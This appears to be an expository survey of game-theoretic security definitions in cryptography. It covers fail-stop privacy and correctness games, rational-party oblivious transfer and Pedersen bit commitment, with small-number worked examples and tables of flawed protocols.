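In the correctness game, a party gets 1 if it does not take part or if it outputs the right result, and 0 if it outputs a wrong one. Suppose a protocol gives the wrong result in one run out of ten. A party that runs it has an expected payoff of 0.9 and would gain 0.1 by staying out, so continuing is not an equilibrium. If the error rate is 2⁻ⁿ instead, the gain from staying out is negligible and continuing is an equilibrium.

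Each correctness game uses one fixed pair of inputs, and continuing must be an equilibrium for every pair, because random inputs could hide a serious fault. For example, a protocol for comparing two 128-bit numbers might fail only when they are equal. Two random numbers are equal with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the average payoff would be almost exactly 1. If the inputs are fixed to be equal, the payoff is 0 and the fault is obvious.

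The correctness theorem says that always continuing is an equilibrium of these games if and only if the protocol computes f correctly. The proof is short:

- If the protocol errs with non-negligible probability ε on some inputs, a party expects at most 1 − ε from continuing and 1 from staying out, so it stays out.
- If the protocol errs with only negligible probability, continuing earns 1 minus a negligible amount. No strategy can earn more than 1, so no deviation gains more than a negligible amount.

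Quitting can't make a correct result wrong, so any error in a completed run comes from the protocol itself. The correctness game therefore mainly tests whether the protocol is worth using, rather than whether a party has an incentive to misbehave.

Asharov and colleagues point out that, in the fail-stop setting, privacy and correctness together imply simulation-based security with abort. That is, a simulator given only a party's input and result could reproduce everything the party sees, but a party may still take its result and quit before the other gets one. Asharov and colleagues treat this problem, fairness, in a separate game.

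### Why a party would bother to start

Both games compare running the protocol with staying out, and even a perfect protocol only matches the utility of staying out. In the privacy game, an owner gets −1/2 whether it runs a perfectly private protocol or never starts, and in the correctness game, a party gets 1 whether it runs a perfectly correct protocol or doesn't take part. If the time or electricity needed to run the program lowers each party's utility by 0.01, both do better by staying out.

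Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players* (2012), raise this objection against the fairness game, where the parties do as well by guessing the result as by computing it. It applies equally here. For the fairness game, Asharov and colleagues reply that one could pay each party a fixed high amount for taking part. In the privacy game, such a reward could hide a leak. Suppose the first firm gets 0.3 for completing the merger protocol. With the flawed version, it then expects −0.75 + 0.3 = −0.45 from continuing, which is better than the −0.5 it gets from never starting. If those are its only two options, it will continue despite the leak. The exact match with the standard definition depends on the party having nothing to gain from the protocol, so the games are good tests of security even though they poorly describe why people use protocols.

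### Empty threats

In a game with several moves, a Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat, meaning a move that a player would not really make when the time came. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives an example with two moves. Player 1 picks a string x and sends f(x), where f is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Player 2 replies with a string of its own. The payoffs are:

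- If both send the all-zero string, each gets 2.
- If only one of them does, each gets −2.
- Otherwise, player 2 wins if its reply equals x, and player 1 wins if not. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1.

Suppose both players choose at random among the other strings. Player 1 nearly always wins and earns about 1. Sending zeros would earn it 2 if player 2 did the same, but player 2's strategy is to reply with something else, which would leave both with −2. Player 1 therefore avoids zeros, and the strategies are in computational Nash equilibrium. But if player 2 actually received zeros, its best reply would be to send zeros back, so player 1 could safely send them.

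Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium at every point of the game, including points the players never expect to reach. This stricter condition, subgame perfection, is hard to state for players with limited computing power, because at any given point some efficient program has the right answer built in and does better than the prescribed one.

The fail-stop game avoids the difficulty. If both parties are supposed to continue every time, a party can deviate only by quitting, which ends the game. The other party then cannot retaliate, because its program produces the final output by a fixed rule. In the related setting of Groce and Katz, by contrast, a party's strategy includes how it will guess the result if its partner quits, and the partner has to take that guess into account. Groce and Katz describe these guesses as "empty threats".

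A Nash equilibrium of a fail-stop game need not be subgame perfect, although Asharov and colleagues state that every one is. For example, a party might refuse to start because its partner plans to quit after receiving the first message, even though the partner would then do better to continue. These strategies can form a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect because the plan to quit is an empty threat. This does not affect the theorems on privacy and correctness, which concern only the equilibrium in which both parties always continue.

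### One party, one property, one way to deviate

These games have three main limits, according to later work. The first, according to *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Oblivious Transfer*, is that each game "essentially" has only one rational player. In the privacy game, only the owner has anything at stake, and the guesser is a fixed program. The foolish guess algorithm in the merger example shows what can go wrong when one side has no interests.

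The second limit is that each property has its own game, so a party cannot weigh privacy against correctness. Suppose the first firm values a right result at 1 and no result at 0, and loses 1 if the second firm guesses its answer. If the leaky merger protocol always gives the right result, the firm expects 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 from running it and −1/2 from staying out. It would therefore run the protocol despite the leak, even though the protocol fails the privacy game. Separate games match the standard definitions easily because those definitions also test one property at a time. Matching them with a single game, as Higo and colleagues set out to do for oblivious transfer, requires showing that a gain on one property cannot make up for a loss on another.

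The third limit is that a party can only quit, which excludes attacks such as a malicious receiver making both private keys in oblivious transfer. Allowing every efficient program while keeping the same payoffs would not fix this, because a Nash equilibrium considers only one party's deviation at a time. When the sender considers deviating, the receiver is honest, so there is no leak for the sender to prevent. When the receiver considers deviating, she gains nothing from learning the sender's second message, so she has no reason to make the extra key. Honest behaviour would therefore remain an equilibrium even in a protocol that any malicious receiver can break. Once parties can run any efficient program, the payoffs must include the guesser's gain, which is unnecessary when parties can only quit.

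## Oblivious transfer: one game with three payoffs for each party

*A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Oblivious Transfer* uses a single game between a sender and a receiver, each of whom may run any efficient program. Each party loses when the other guesses its secret, loses when the receiver ends up with a wrong message, and gains when it guesses the other's secret. The fail-stop games leave out this gain. For two-message OT protocols, both parties being honest is a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the protocol is cryptographically secure.

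### Why two messages

In a two-message protocol, such as the construction with two public keys, the receiver sends a request and the sender sends a reply. The sender cannot influence the request, because the receiver sends it before she hears from him, and it is his only source of information about her choice bit c. Her choice is therefore private exactly when no efficient program can tell a request for message 0 from a request for message 1.

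The sender's privacy is harder to define, because a cheating receiver need not have a choice bit. Pinkas (2011) explains in lecture slides why limiting the protocol to two messages helps here too. The receiver has to send her request before she has seen anything, so it should commit her to one of the sender's two inputs. The definition requires that, for every possible request, the reply reveal nothing about one of the inputs. In a longer protocol, she could wait for some of the sender's messages and let her choice depend on them. Pinkas adds that cryptographers knew how to define privacy on its own only for the two-message case.

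The 2012 paper handles cheating receivers with a function called Choice, which takes the receiver's program and assigns her a choice bit. If the program always asks for message 1, Choice returns 1, and the sender's privacy then requires that she learn nothing about message 0. If she can read both messages, neither value satisfies the definition and the protocol is insecure. Choice may be impossible to compute efficiently, but this doesn't matter because neither party has to run it. *Two-Message Statistically Sender-Private OT from LWE* (Brakerski and Döttling, 2018) uses an extractor for the same purpose, which has unlimited computing power and reads the choice bit from the request instead of the program.

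Cryptographers would normally prefer a simulation-based definition, but Brakerski and Döttling point out that no two-message protocol can satisfy one against malicious parties without extra help, such as a random string that both parties trust. Kalai (2005), in *Smooth Projective Hashing and Two-Message Oblivious Transfer*, notes that under the weaker definition neither party is guaranteed to "know" its own input, and a malicious sender may be able to make his messages depend on the receiver's request, though without learning her choice.

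### How the game runs

The game has five steps:

1. A probability distribution supplies three messages of equal length, x₀, x₁ and x.
2. If the receiver runs the prescribed program, a fair coin sets her choice bit c. If she runs any other program, Choice sets c.
3. Another fair coin sets a hidden bit b. If b is 0, the sender's input is (x₀, x₁). If b is 1, x replaces the message that the receiver did not choose.
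4. The parties run the protocol, and the receiver outputs a message.
5. The sender guesses c from everything he saw. The receiver guesses b from everything she saw and the two candidate pairs.

Suppose a buyer wants the report on company 0. The seller has that report and a report on company 1, which is either favourable or unfavourable. The buyer gets the report she wants in either case. She also guesses whether the report on company 1 is favourable, which tests whether she has learned anything about it.

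As printed, the third step replaces the message that the receiver chose. This must be a mistake, because an honest receiver could then work out b from her own output, and every correct protocol would fail.

A strategy consists of a program for running the protocol and a guess algorithm. The honest strategy is to run the prescribed program and guess by tossing a coin. Let P_S be the probability that the sender guesses c correctly, P_R the probability that the receiver guesses b correctly, and Q the probability that the run does not end in an error. The utilities are

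u_S = −α_S·(P_R − ½) + β_S·(Q − 1) + γ_S·(P_S − ½)

u_R = −α_R·(P_S − ½) + β_R·(Q − 1) + γ_R·(P_R − ½)

where all six weights are positive constants. In terms of the four wishes behind the 2007 tables, α stands for privacy, β for correctness and γ for voyeurism. Exclusiveness has no term.

A run ends in an error only if it finishes without aborting and the receiver outputs something other than the message she chose. Blind guessing adds nothing to either party's payoff, and an error-free protocol incurs no penalty, so two honest parties each get 0 in a perfect protocol.

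### Three broken protocols

Suppose all six weights are 2. A party that always guesses correctly then gains 2 × (1 − ½) = 1. Each of the following protocols breaks one of the three security properties.

| Protocol | Payoff from honesty | Profitable deviation | Payoff from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver sends c openly and the sender returns that message | 0 | The sender names the c he has seen | 1 |
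| The sender sends both messages openly | 0 | The receiver compares the unchosen message with the candidates | 1 |
| The receiver's output is wrong one time in ten | −0.2 | The sender stops after the request | 0 |

In the two protocols that leak, a cheating party still sends exactly the prescribed messages and changes only the guess. To cheat in the construction with two public keys, the receiver also has to change how she makes the keys. If she secretly keeps both private keys, she always guesses b correctly and earns 1.

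With other weights, the deviations in the table gain γ_S/2, γ_R/2 and β_S/10. These gains are positive for any positive weights, and the general proof works the same way.

### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, the protocol is correct and private for both parties if and only if the honest strategies form a Nash equilibrium, ignoring negligible gains. The 2012 paper doesn't specify for which distributions of messages the equilibrium has to hold. The theorem seems to require all of them, since an average can hide rare faults.

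A party who deviates always faces an honest partner, who guesses by tossing a coin and so is right half the time whatever the deviator does. This simplifies the proof, because the deviator's α term is always zero and only the β and γ terms can change.

Suppose first that the protocol is secure. The β term can never be positive, and for honest parties it is within a negligible amount of zero, so deviating can raise it by only a negligible amount. Privacy for the receiver means that no efficient sender guesses c with probability above ½ plus a negligible amount. Privacy for the sender puts the same limit on an efficient receiver's chance of guessing b. Deviating can therefore raise the γ term by only a negligible amount too, so no deviation is worthwhile.

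For the other direction, suppose that one of the properties fails by a non-negligible amount ε. There are three cases:

- The protocol is not correct, so honest runs end in an error with probability at least ε. The sender can wait for the request and then stop. This removes the errors and raises his β term by at least β_S·ε. He still guesses at random, so his γ term does not change.
- The protocol is correct but does not protect the receiver, so some sender can guess c with probability at least ½ + ε. All his information comes from the request, which is the same whatever program he runs. He can therefore send the prescribed reply and then use the better guess. The receiver still gets the right message, and he gains at least γ_S·ε.
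- The protocol is correct and protects the receiver but does not protect the sender. The receiver can then run some program that lets her guess b with probability at least ½ + ε, which raises her γ term by at least γ_R·ε.

In the two cases where the sender deviates, no other term falls, so his gain doesn't depend on the weights. The receiver, however, may lose the message she wanted if she cheats. Suppose a flawed protocol answers any malformed request with the bitwise sum of the two messages, which has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. She can compare this sum with the candidate pairs and always guess b correctly, which raises her payoff by 1 if the weights are 2. But if the messages are random 128-bit strings, she can't recover either of them from the sum, so her output is almost certainly wrong and her payoff falls by 2. She is better off being honest, even though the protocol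 is insecure.

The 2012 paper avoids this problem by treating a cheating receiver's run as unfinished, so she loses nothing by not getting her message. Without this convention, the result would depend on the weights, at least for random messages. The convention makes the theorem work, but it is an odd assumption for a buyer, who would normally mind losing the report she came for.

### A Diffie–Hellman protocol with small numbers

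Naor and Pinkas, and independently Aiello, Ishai and Reingold, published practical two-message protocols in 2001. In a small example of the version in Pinkas's slides, the parties divide the result of each calculation by 23 and keep only the remainder. The powers of 2 then repeat every eleven steps, since 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves the remainder 1. The eleven different powers serve as the possible messages and keys.

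Suppose the receiver wants message 0.

1. She picks two secret exponents, 3 and 5. She computes 2³ = 8, 2⁵ = 9 and 2³ˣ⁵ = 16. She also computes 2⁷ = 13, where 7 is another random exponent. She sends 8, 9, 16 and 13. For message 1, she would swap the last two numbers.
2. The sender checks that the last two numbers differ. For each message he picks two random exponents, u and v, and computes a hint, 8ᵘ × 2ᵛ. The key for message 0 is 16ᵘ × 9ᵛ, and the key for message 1 is 13ᵘ × 9ᵛ. With u = 2 and v = 6 for message 0, the hint is 2 and the key is 9. With u = 4 and v = 5 for message 1, the hint is 18 and the key is 6. He locks each message by multiplying it by its key. If the messages are 4 and 2, he sends the locked messages 13 and 12 together with the two hints.
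3. The receiver raises the hint for message 0 to the power of her secret exponent 5. She gets 2⁵ = 9, which is the key, and unlocks the message 4.

If she does the same with the hint for message 1, she gets 18⁵ = 3, but the key is 6. More computing power would not help her, because eleven pairs of u and v produce the hint 18, one for each possible u. Each pair gives a different key, and all eleven keys are equally likely. The locked message could therefore be any of the eleven messages, and she guesses b correctly exactly half the time.

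She could try to cheat by sending 16 twice. All eleven pairs would then lead to the same key, 3, and she could unlock both messages. The sender prevents this by checking that the two numbers are different. At most one of two different numbers can equal 2³ˣ⁵, so at least one message stays hidden whatever she sends.

The sender learns c if he can tell which of the last two numbers is 2³ˣ⁵. He can do this with numbers this small by listing the powers of 2 and seeing that 8 is 2³ and 9 is 2⁵. For very large numbers, the protocol relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that no efficient program can tell the two numbers apart with more than a negligible advantage. Pinkas proves that a sender who could learn c would violate this assumption. Someone given two powers and two candidates for their combined power, in random order, could send him all four numbers as a request, and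 his guess of c would identify the right candidate.

The sender gains nothing by tampering with his reply either, because the receiver sends nothing back. If he corrupts one of the two messages, her output is wrong half the time and he loses β_S/2. If he sends no reply, he gets 0, the same as if he were honest.

In this protocol, the sender's secret is safe even from a receiver with unlimited computing power, but the receiver's secret is safe only if the assumption holds. Pinkas also shows that no OT protocol can protect both parties unconditionally.

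Kalai turned the idea into a general construction. The receiver sends two elements, and the sender derives a key and a hint from each. The hint determines the key if the element belongs to a certain set, and otherwise reveals almost nothing about the key. The sender only needs a way to check that at least one element lies outside the set, even if a malicious receiver chose the set. Kalai used the construction to build two more protocols from problems related to factoring.

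A large quantum computer could break protocols based on factoring or Diffie–Hellman, so Brakerski and Döttling used lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The request describes a lattice, and the sender encodes one message with that lattice and the other with its dual, a related lattice. At least one of the two lattices must contain short vectors, which make the message encoded with it unrecoverable, so one message is always hidden. *A Framework for Statistically Sender Private OT with Optimal Rate* (2023) returned to Diffie–Hellman, combined with a second assumption, and reduced the total communication for k transfers to little more than 2k bits, close to the theoretical minimum.

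### Coin-toss guesses, deterministic receivers and free exits

The 2012 paper presents its game as an improvement on the fail-stop games because two rational parties play it. The utilities do treat both parties as rational, but the equilibrium depends little on this. An honest partner guesses by tossing a coin, so setting both α weights to zero would not change the theorem. The paper's proof does consider a sender who deviates to protect his own messages, but that case can never occur, because a coin toss never puts his messages at risk.

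This matters for flawed protocols in which the sender can learn c only through an attack that also gives the receiver both of his messages. With α_S = 6 and γ_S = 2, he would gain 1 in utility from learning c and lose 3 if the receiver used both messages, which should deter him. But in this game, the honest receiver guesses by tossing a coin even when she has both messages. The sender therefore loses nothing by attacking, so honesty is not an equilibrium. The parties in the game are effectively as reckless with their own secrets as the attacker in the standard definition, which largely explains why the two definitions agree. The question of whether a definition may fix the opponent's guess algorithm comes up again with the millionaires' problem.

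Another difficulty is that the paper requires the receiver's program to be deterministic, meaning it uses no random numbers. If this applies to the honest receiver, no protocol can be secure. Her request for message 0 would always be the same, and so would her request for message 1. If the two requests differed, the sender could compute both and recognise the one he received. If they were identical, he would send the same kind of reply either way, and she could decode both messages from it. The Diffie–Hellman receiver, for example, relies on random exponents.

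Kalai's definition requires only the cheating receiver to be deterministic. This restriction loses no generality, because a cheat who uses random numbers does no better on average than one who fixes them at their most favourable values. The theorem seems to hold with this change. One could also read the choice bit from the request, as Brakerski and Döttling do. Crépeau, Savvides and colleagues (2006), in *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Two-Party Secure Function Evaluation*, found a related fault in earlier definitions of OT. Those definitions let a dishonest receiver change her choice only by a fixed rule, although she could choose at random even if a trusted person carried out the transfer.

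The treatment of aborted runs is also a compromise. Suppose an aborted run counted as an error and gave the sender a payoff of −2. In the protocol that fails one time in ten, his expected payoff from honesty would be −0.2, so he would prefer honesty to stopping. Unless he could correct the fault, the protocol could be an equilibrium despite its errors. Treating aborted runs as harmless avoids this, but then, as in the fail-stop games, neither party has a reason to use even a perfect protocol, and a reward for finished runs could hide errors.

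In the later version that also covers bit commitment, Higo and colleagues state the utilities more generally, based on the parties' preferences.

### Oblivious transfer inside a larger protocol

Cryptographers mostly use OT as a component. For example, one transfer can settle the merger question from the fail-stop games. The first firm acts as sender, with "no" as message 0 and its own answer as message 1. The second firm asks for message 0 if its answer is no and message 1 if it is yes. It receives a yes only if both firms are willing. Pinkas uses the same construction and suggests dating as an application.

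In a larger protocol, the parties keep interacting after the transfer, which can change which deviations benefit them. Suppose a seller replaces the report on company 1 with gibberish. With all weights at 2, he loses 1 because the buyer gets a wrong result half the time, and he gains nothing in the OT game. But if the buyer complains whenever she receives gibberish, he can tell which report she ordered by whether she complains, which adds γ_S/2 to his utility. Overall, he breaks even if γ_S is 2 and gains 1 if it is 4. No OT protocol can prevent this, because the sender can enter any two messages he likes. Crépeau and colleagues make a similar point about definitions that let an honest party abort, since the abort may reveal something about that party's input.

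A seller can also misuse the request by forwarding its four Diffie–Hellman numbers to another seller as his own order. He doesn't know which report he has ordered, but it is the one the buyer wants. If a later step rewards two customers for making the same choice, copying always earns the reward, while guessing independently earns it half the time.

Pinkas warns that definitions that cover only privacy do not guarantee security when protocols are combined. As a partial remedy, the receiver can add a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret exponent used to compute the first number in her request. A simulator can then extract the exponent and work out which message she asked for. The proof lengthens the protocol from two messages to six rounds. It also adds nine exponentiations, which take up most of the computing time, to the original thirteen. Simulating a malicious sender as well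 requires further changes and brings the total to 26 exponentiations.

Simulation-based security allows protocols to run safely one after another. If they run at the same time, cryptographers usually require universal composability (UC), which means that a protocol remains secure alongside any other protocols. Crépeau and colleagues note that UC is so demanding that even bit commitment cannot achieve it without further assumptions.

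Goto and Shikata asked whether combining game-theoretically secure protocols gives another game-theoretically secure protocol. They used local universal composability, a variant of universal composability (UC) that Canetti and Vald (2012) introduced in *Universally Composable Security with Local Adversaries*. Ordinary UC security assumes one central attacker who controls all the dishonest parties and shares information among them, which fits poorly with a game in which each party pursues its own interests. In the local version, each dishonest party has its own attacker, and a separate simulator has to reproduce that attacker's behaviour from local information.

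Goto and Shikata's main tool is a compiler that turns any two-party protocol secure against semi-honest parties into one secure against malicious parties in the local framework. Such compilers usually follow an idea of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Each party commits to its input and random numbers at the start, then proves in zero knowledge that every message follows from them as the protocol prescribes. In the construction with two public keys, the receiver would have to prove that she had picked the second key at random in the prescribed way. The sender would also contribute to her random numbers, so that she could not choose values that gave her the private key.

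Goto and Shikata applied their compiler to OT and obtained a protocol with both UC security and game-theoretic security. The first leads naturally to the second, because a party with these utilities has almost nothing to gain by deviating from a protocol that is correct and keeps both secrets. This part of the 2012 proof does not depend on the number of messages. The converse relies on the two-message form, because the prying sender must be able to learn everything from the request and still send an honest reply.

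### Tests and preferences in later work

Later work on two-message OT often uses definitions that cryptographers call game-based, although they involve no payoffs or equilibria. Each game is a test that an attacker should pass only with limited probability. For example, *Natural Barriers to Quantum Extraction* (2026) uses a test for cheating receivers that needs no function like Choice. After the receiver has sent her request and received the reply, a fair coin decides which of the two messages she has to output. The protocol is secure if no efficient quantum program succeeds with probability more than negligibly above ½.

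A receiver who knows exactly one message is right about half the time if the messages are long and random, and one who knows both is always right. A γ term based on this success rate would be easy to define but would miss partial leaks. If the receiver knows one 128-bit message and half the bits of the other, she still has almost no chance of naming the other in full, so the protocol passes. In the game with the hidden bit b, she could nearly always guess b correctly by comparing the bits she knows with the candidates.

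Yasunaga, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, later studied a "timid" attacker with Fujita and Koshiba in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020). A sender and a receiver who trust each other communicate over several channels, some of which the attacker controls. The attacker wants to read or alter messages but does not want its tampering detected. Against an ordinary malicious attacker, perfect security requires that the attacker control fewer than half the channels. Against a timid one, the paper achieves it as long as the attacker does not control every channel. With five channels, the attacker may therefore control four instead of two. The OT game cannot produce a gain of this kind, because a protocol is secure in that game exactly when it is secure by the standard definition.

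## Bit commitment: hiding, binding and opening in a single game

Two-message oblivious transfer (OT) ends with the sender's reply. Bit commitment has two phases, and the receiver is supposed to learn the committed bit in the open phase but must not know it during the commit phase. In their 2013 paper, Higo and colleagues designed a game for bit commitment, again between a rational sender and a rational receiver who may run any efficient program. They proved that the honest strategies form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the scheme is hiding, binding and correct. The theorem holds for any number of messages and without a formula for the parties' utilities.

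### Pedersen's scheme with small numbers

Torben Pedersen published a commitment scheme in 1991 that is a good test case. The parties can run it with the eleven powers of 2 from the Diffie–Hellman example, again dividing every result by 23 and keeping the remainder.

1. The receiver picks a secret exponent from 1 to 10, say 4, and sends h = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The sender checks that h is one of the eleven powers and is not 1. He picks a random number r from 0 to 10 and sends C = 2ᵇ × hʳ, where b is his bit. With b = 1 and r = 3, he sends 2 × 16³, which leaves the remainder 4. This ends the commit phase.
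3. To open the commitment, the sender reveals b and r, and the receiver recomputes C.

The receiver learns nothing about b from C = 4, even with unlimited computing power. The sender could equally have committed to 0 with r = 6, because 16⁶ also leaves the remainder 4. For each of the eleven values of C, exactly one r fits b = 0 and exactly one fits b = 1.

A dishonest sender who finds that second opening knows that 2 × 16³ equals 16⁶, so 16³ equals 2. Exponents repeat every eleven steps, and 3 × 4 = 12 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 11, so h must be 2⁴. Anyone who can open the commitment both ways can therefore work out the receiver's secret exponent. With only eleven powers, the sender can try them all, but in a group of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, a blind search through 2⁴⁰ exponents succeeds with probability about 2⁻²¹⁶. Binding relies on the assumption that no efficient program finds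 the exponent with more than negligible probability.

### How the game runs

Bit commitment is harder to turn into a game than OT. For hiding, the receiver has to guess the bit between the commit and opening phases, because she is entitled to know it afterwards. Binding is harder still, because it concerns whether the sender could have opened the same commitment differently. An honest sender opens a commitment only once, so the game has to add a second opening.

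The sender brings three programs: one for the commit phase, one for the open phase and a program F that looks for openings. The receiver brings a program for the commit phase and a guess algorithm D. The game then goes as follows:

1. A fair coin sets the sender's bit b.
2. The parties run the commit phase.
3. D guesses b from everything the receiver has seen.
4. F takes everything the sender has seen, including his random numbers, and produces two strings, one for opening the commitment as 0 and one for opening it as 1.
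5. The parties run the open phase twice from the same commitment. In one trial the sender claims that the bit is 0, and in the other that it is 1.

Three variables record the outcome, each of them 1 or 0:

- *guess* is 1 if D named the right bit.
- *amb* (for an ambiguous commitment) is 1 if the receiver accepted both trial openings.
- *suc* is 1 if she accepted the trial opening of the true bit, or if either party quit along the way.

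Suppose the parties use Pedersen's scheme in a group of order 11. F tries the exponents and returns r = 3 for the bit 1 and r = 6 for the bit 0. The receiver accepts both, so *amb* and *suc* are 1. D can do no better than guessing at random, so *guess* is 1 half the time.

The receiver must use the prescribed program in the open phase. If she could write her own, she might reject every opening, which would lower *amb* to 0 whatever the sender did, or accept every opening, which would raise *suc* to 1. Higo and colleagues exclude such strategies because they make the opening meaningless. This restriction does not seem necessary for the theorem, because in a secure scheme *amb* is almost always 0 and *suc* almost always 1 anyway, so the receiver could gain nothing by changing how she checks.

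### Preferences over programs

The sender wants to keep the receiver from learning his bit before the open phase, and he wants to be able to choose which bit to open. The receiver wants to learn the bit before that phase, but she does not want the sender to be able to change it. She also wants the true bit to open successfully unless somebody has quit.

Let g be the distance between one half and the probability that D guesses right. From here on, *amb* and *suc* stand for the probabilities that these variables are 1. The preferences then look like this:

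| | g | *amb* | *suc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Lower is better | Higher is better | Doesn't matter |
| Receiver | Higher is better | Lower is better | Higher is better |

*A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Oblivious Transfer* combined the preferences in a weighted sum. The commitment paper requires only that a party's utility rise when one of its probabilities improves by a non-negligible amount and the others change by at most a negligible amount. A weighted sum meets this requirement if we ignore negligible differences, but so do many other rules. If one probability improves and another gets worse, the definition does not specify whether the party is better or worse off.

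Strictly speaking, the definition is too loose. It lists when a utility must rise but doesn't rule out other reasons for it to rise. A sender who also liked short messages would satisfy the definition, yet have a reason to deviate from a perfectly secure scheme. The proof assumes that a higher utility always comes from an improvement in one of the listed probabilities, so the definition has to state this assumption.

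After a single run, the sender wants the guess to be wrong and the receiver wants it to be right. But Higo and colleagues define preferences over programs, arguing that people may use a protocol many times and then care more about having a good protocol than about the outcome of one run. The receiver learns as much from a guess algorithm that is right 10% of the time as from one that is right 90% of the time, because she can reverse its answers, and g is 0.4 in both cases.

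Measuring the distance from one half also avoids a fault in the fail-stop privacy game, where a firm could gain by making a foolish guessing algorithm fail every time. A sender who tried this here would turn a guess that is right half the time into one that is always wrong. That would raise g from 0 to ½, which he dislikes.

Preferences over programs also let Higo and colleagues use plain Nash equilibrium, whereas the OT paper needed an equilibrium that ignores negligible gains. Here the utilities ignore those gains instead. In a scheme that is only computationally hiding, a receiver who tests one more value of r improves her chances by a negligible amount, so her utility stays the same. Higo and colleagues do not regard this difference between the papers as essential, though it makes the theorem and its proof shorter. A utility now belongs to a program at all key lengths together, because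 "negligible" has no meaning at a single key length.

### The theorem and its five cases

A scheme is game-theoretically secure if neither party can raise its utility by changing its program for running the protocol. This must hold for every guess algorithm D and every opening finder F. Unlike the guess algorithms in the OT game, D and F are not part of the strategies, so they stay fixed when a party deviates. By the theorem, a scheme is game-theoretically secure if and only if it is cryptographically secure.

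A secure scheme gives an equilibrium because neither party can improve any of the three quantities in their own favor by deviating. When both parties are honest, g and *amb* are 0 and *suc* is 1, apart from negligible differences. The sender cannot push g below 0, and binding prevents him from raising *amb*. Hiding prevents the receiver from raising g, and *amb* and *suc* already have the values she wants. The equilibrium therefore doesn't depend on how the parties would weigh a gain against a loss.

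This argument needs a small correction to the definition of hiding so that the bit is random, as it is in the game. The printed definition must hold for each fixed bit, which no scheme could satisfy, because a program that always answers 0 is right every time if the bit is 0.

The other direction is harder because someone who attacks an insecure scheme might lose on one preference what he gains on another, and without fixed weights nobody can tell whether the attack is worthwhile. Higo and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing D and F for each kind of failure so that only the relevant probability changes. They repeatedly use two simple choices, a D that tosses a coin and an honest F that returns the true opening for b and a blank for the other bit.

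They also make heavy use of quitting. If a party quits before the first message, D has nothing to go on, so g is 0. There is no commitment to open, so *amb* is 0, and *suc* is 1 because it counts every aborted run as a success. A run that never starts therefore scores exactly as well as a perfect scheme, and a party that suffers from a flaw can escape it by quitting. The proof has five cases:

1. Openings sometimes fail even though both parties are honest. The receiver quits at once, which raises *suc* to 1.
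2. The scheme is correct, but an honest sender can open his commitment both ways. The receiver quits at once, which lowers *amb* to 0.
3. The scheme is correct, and a sender can open his commitment both ways only if he departs from the protocol. He does so, which raises *amb*. The receiver guesses by tossing a coin, so g stays at 0.
4. The scheme is correct and binding, but an honest receiver can tell something about the bit from what she sees. The sender quits at once, which lowers g to 0.
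5. The scheme is correct and binding, and the receiver can learn about the bit only if she departs from the protocol. She does so, which raises g, and then stays out of the open phase. The run counts as aborted, so *amb* is 0 and *suc* is 1 even if her attack has spoiled the commitment.

A receiver who skips the open phase seems to break the rule that she must use the prescribed opening program. She can avoid breaking it by quitting at the end of the commit phase, when she has seen everything she needs.

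With the honest F, a blank must count as a failed opening. If the sender's program instead stopped on receiving a blank, the trial opening of the wrong bit would count as an abort, which would set *suc* to 1 in every run and hide the errors that the proof is meant to detect. The receiver must also reject the blank, which she would not do in a scheme where she accepts anything.

### Seven schemes and who deviates

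The table below shows the results for three deliberately bad schemes and four versions of Pedersen's. In each row, D and F are programs that exploit the scheme's flaw, if there is one. An entry of 0 means zero or negligible probability.

| Scheme | g, *amb*, *suc* with honest parties | Profitable deviation | g, *amb*, *suc* after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender announces his bit in the commit phase | ½, 0, 1 | The sender quits at once | 0, 0, 1 |
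| The sender commits with an empty message, and the receiver later accepts either bit | 0, 1, 1 | The receiver quits at once | 0, 0, 1 |
| An otherwise secure scheme in which one opening in twenty fails | 0, 0, 0.95 | The receiver quits at once | 0, 0, 1 |
| Pedersen's scheme with eleven powers | 0, 1, 1 | The receiver quits at once | 0, 0, 1 |
| Pedersen's scheme at full size | 0, 0, 1 | None | |
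| The same, but the sender chooses h | 0, 0, 1 | The sender computes h from an exponent he knows | 0, 1, 1 |
| The same, but the sender does not check h | 0, 0, 1 | The receiver sends h = 1 | ½, 0, 1 |

The last two rows show why the details of the commit phase matter. If the sender chooses h, he could be required to do so by squaring a random number, because the nonzero squares modulo 23 are the eleven powers of 2. With a full-size modulus, an honest sender would then not know the exponent of h and could open his commitment only one way. A cheating sender would pick the exponent first and compute h from it, and the receiver could not tell the difference. With exponent 4, for example, he could open C = 4 as a 1 with r = 3 or as a 0 with r = 6, without any search.

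If the receiver chooses h and the sender doesn't check it, the receiver can send h = 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the random number r no longer hides the bit. The commitment is 1 if the bit is 0 and 2 if the bit is 1. The receiver can still go on to the open phase, because the true opening passes her check. She loses nothing by attacking, and she doesn't need the late exit used in the general proof.

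With eleven powers, the party who deviates is the victim. F finds both openings from what an honest sender has seen. Since F is not part of the sender's strategy, he has nothing to change, but the receiver deviates because she does not want to play against a sender who can choose his bit. Similarly, when the sender announces his bit, the receiver only has to read it, which is not a deviation. The sender then leaves, which breaks the equilibrium.

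The wish to protect one's own secret had no effect on the result in the OT game, but it matters in the commitment game. If a party can exploit a flaw while following the protocol, the victim has a reason to quit to protect its secret. If exploiting the flaw requires deviating from the protocol, the cheat has a reason to deviate because it gains by doing so. The game detects both kinds of flaw because it in effect combines the victim's incentive to quit, from the fail-stop games, with the cheat's incentive to attack, from the OT game.

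### Trade-offs and the free exit

The choice of D can hide a trade-off. Suppose a flawed scheme allows a commitment that the receiver will accept as either bit, but the sender has to send a bit in the clear along with it. A sender who cares more about secrecy than about being able to change the bit might not use it. The proof removes this deterrent by having the receiver toss a coin even when she can see the bit, much as in the OT game.

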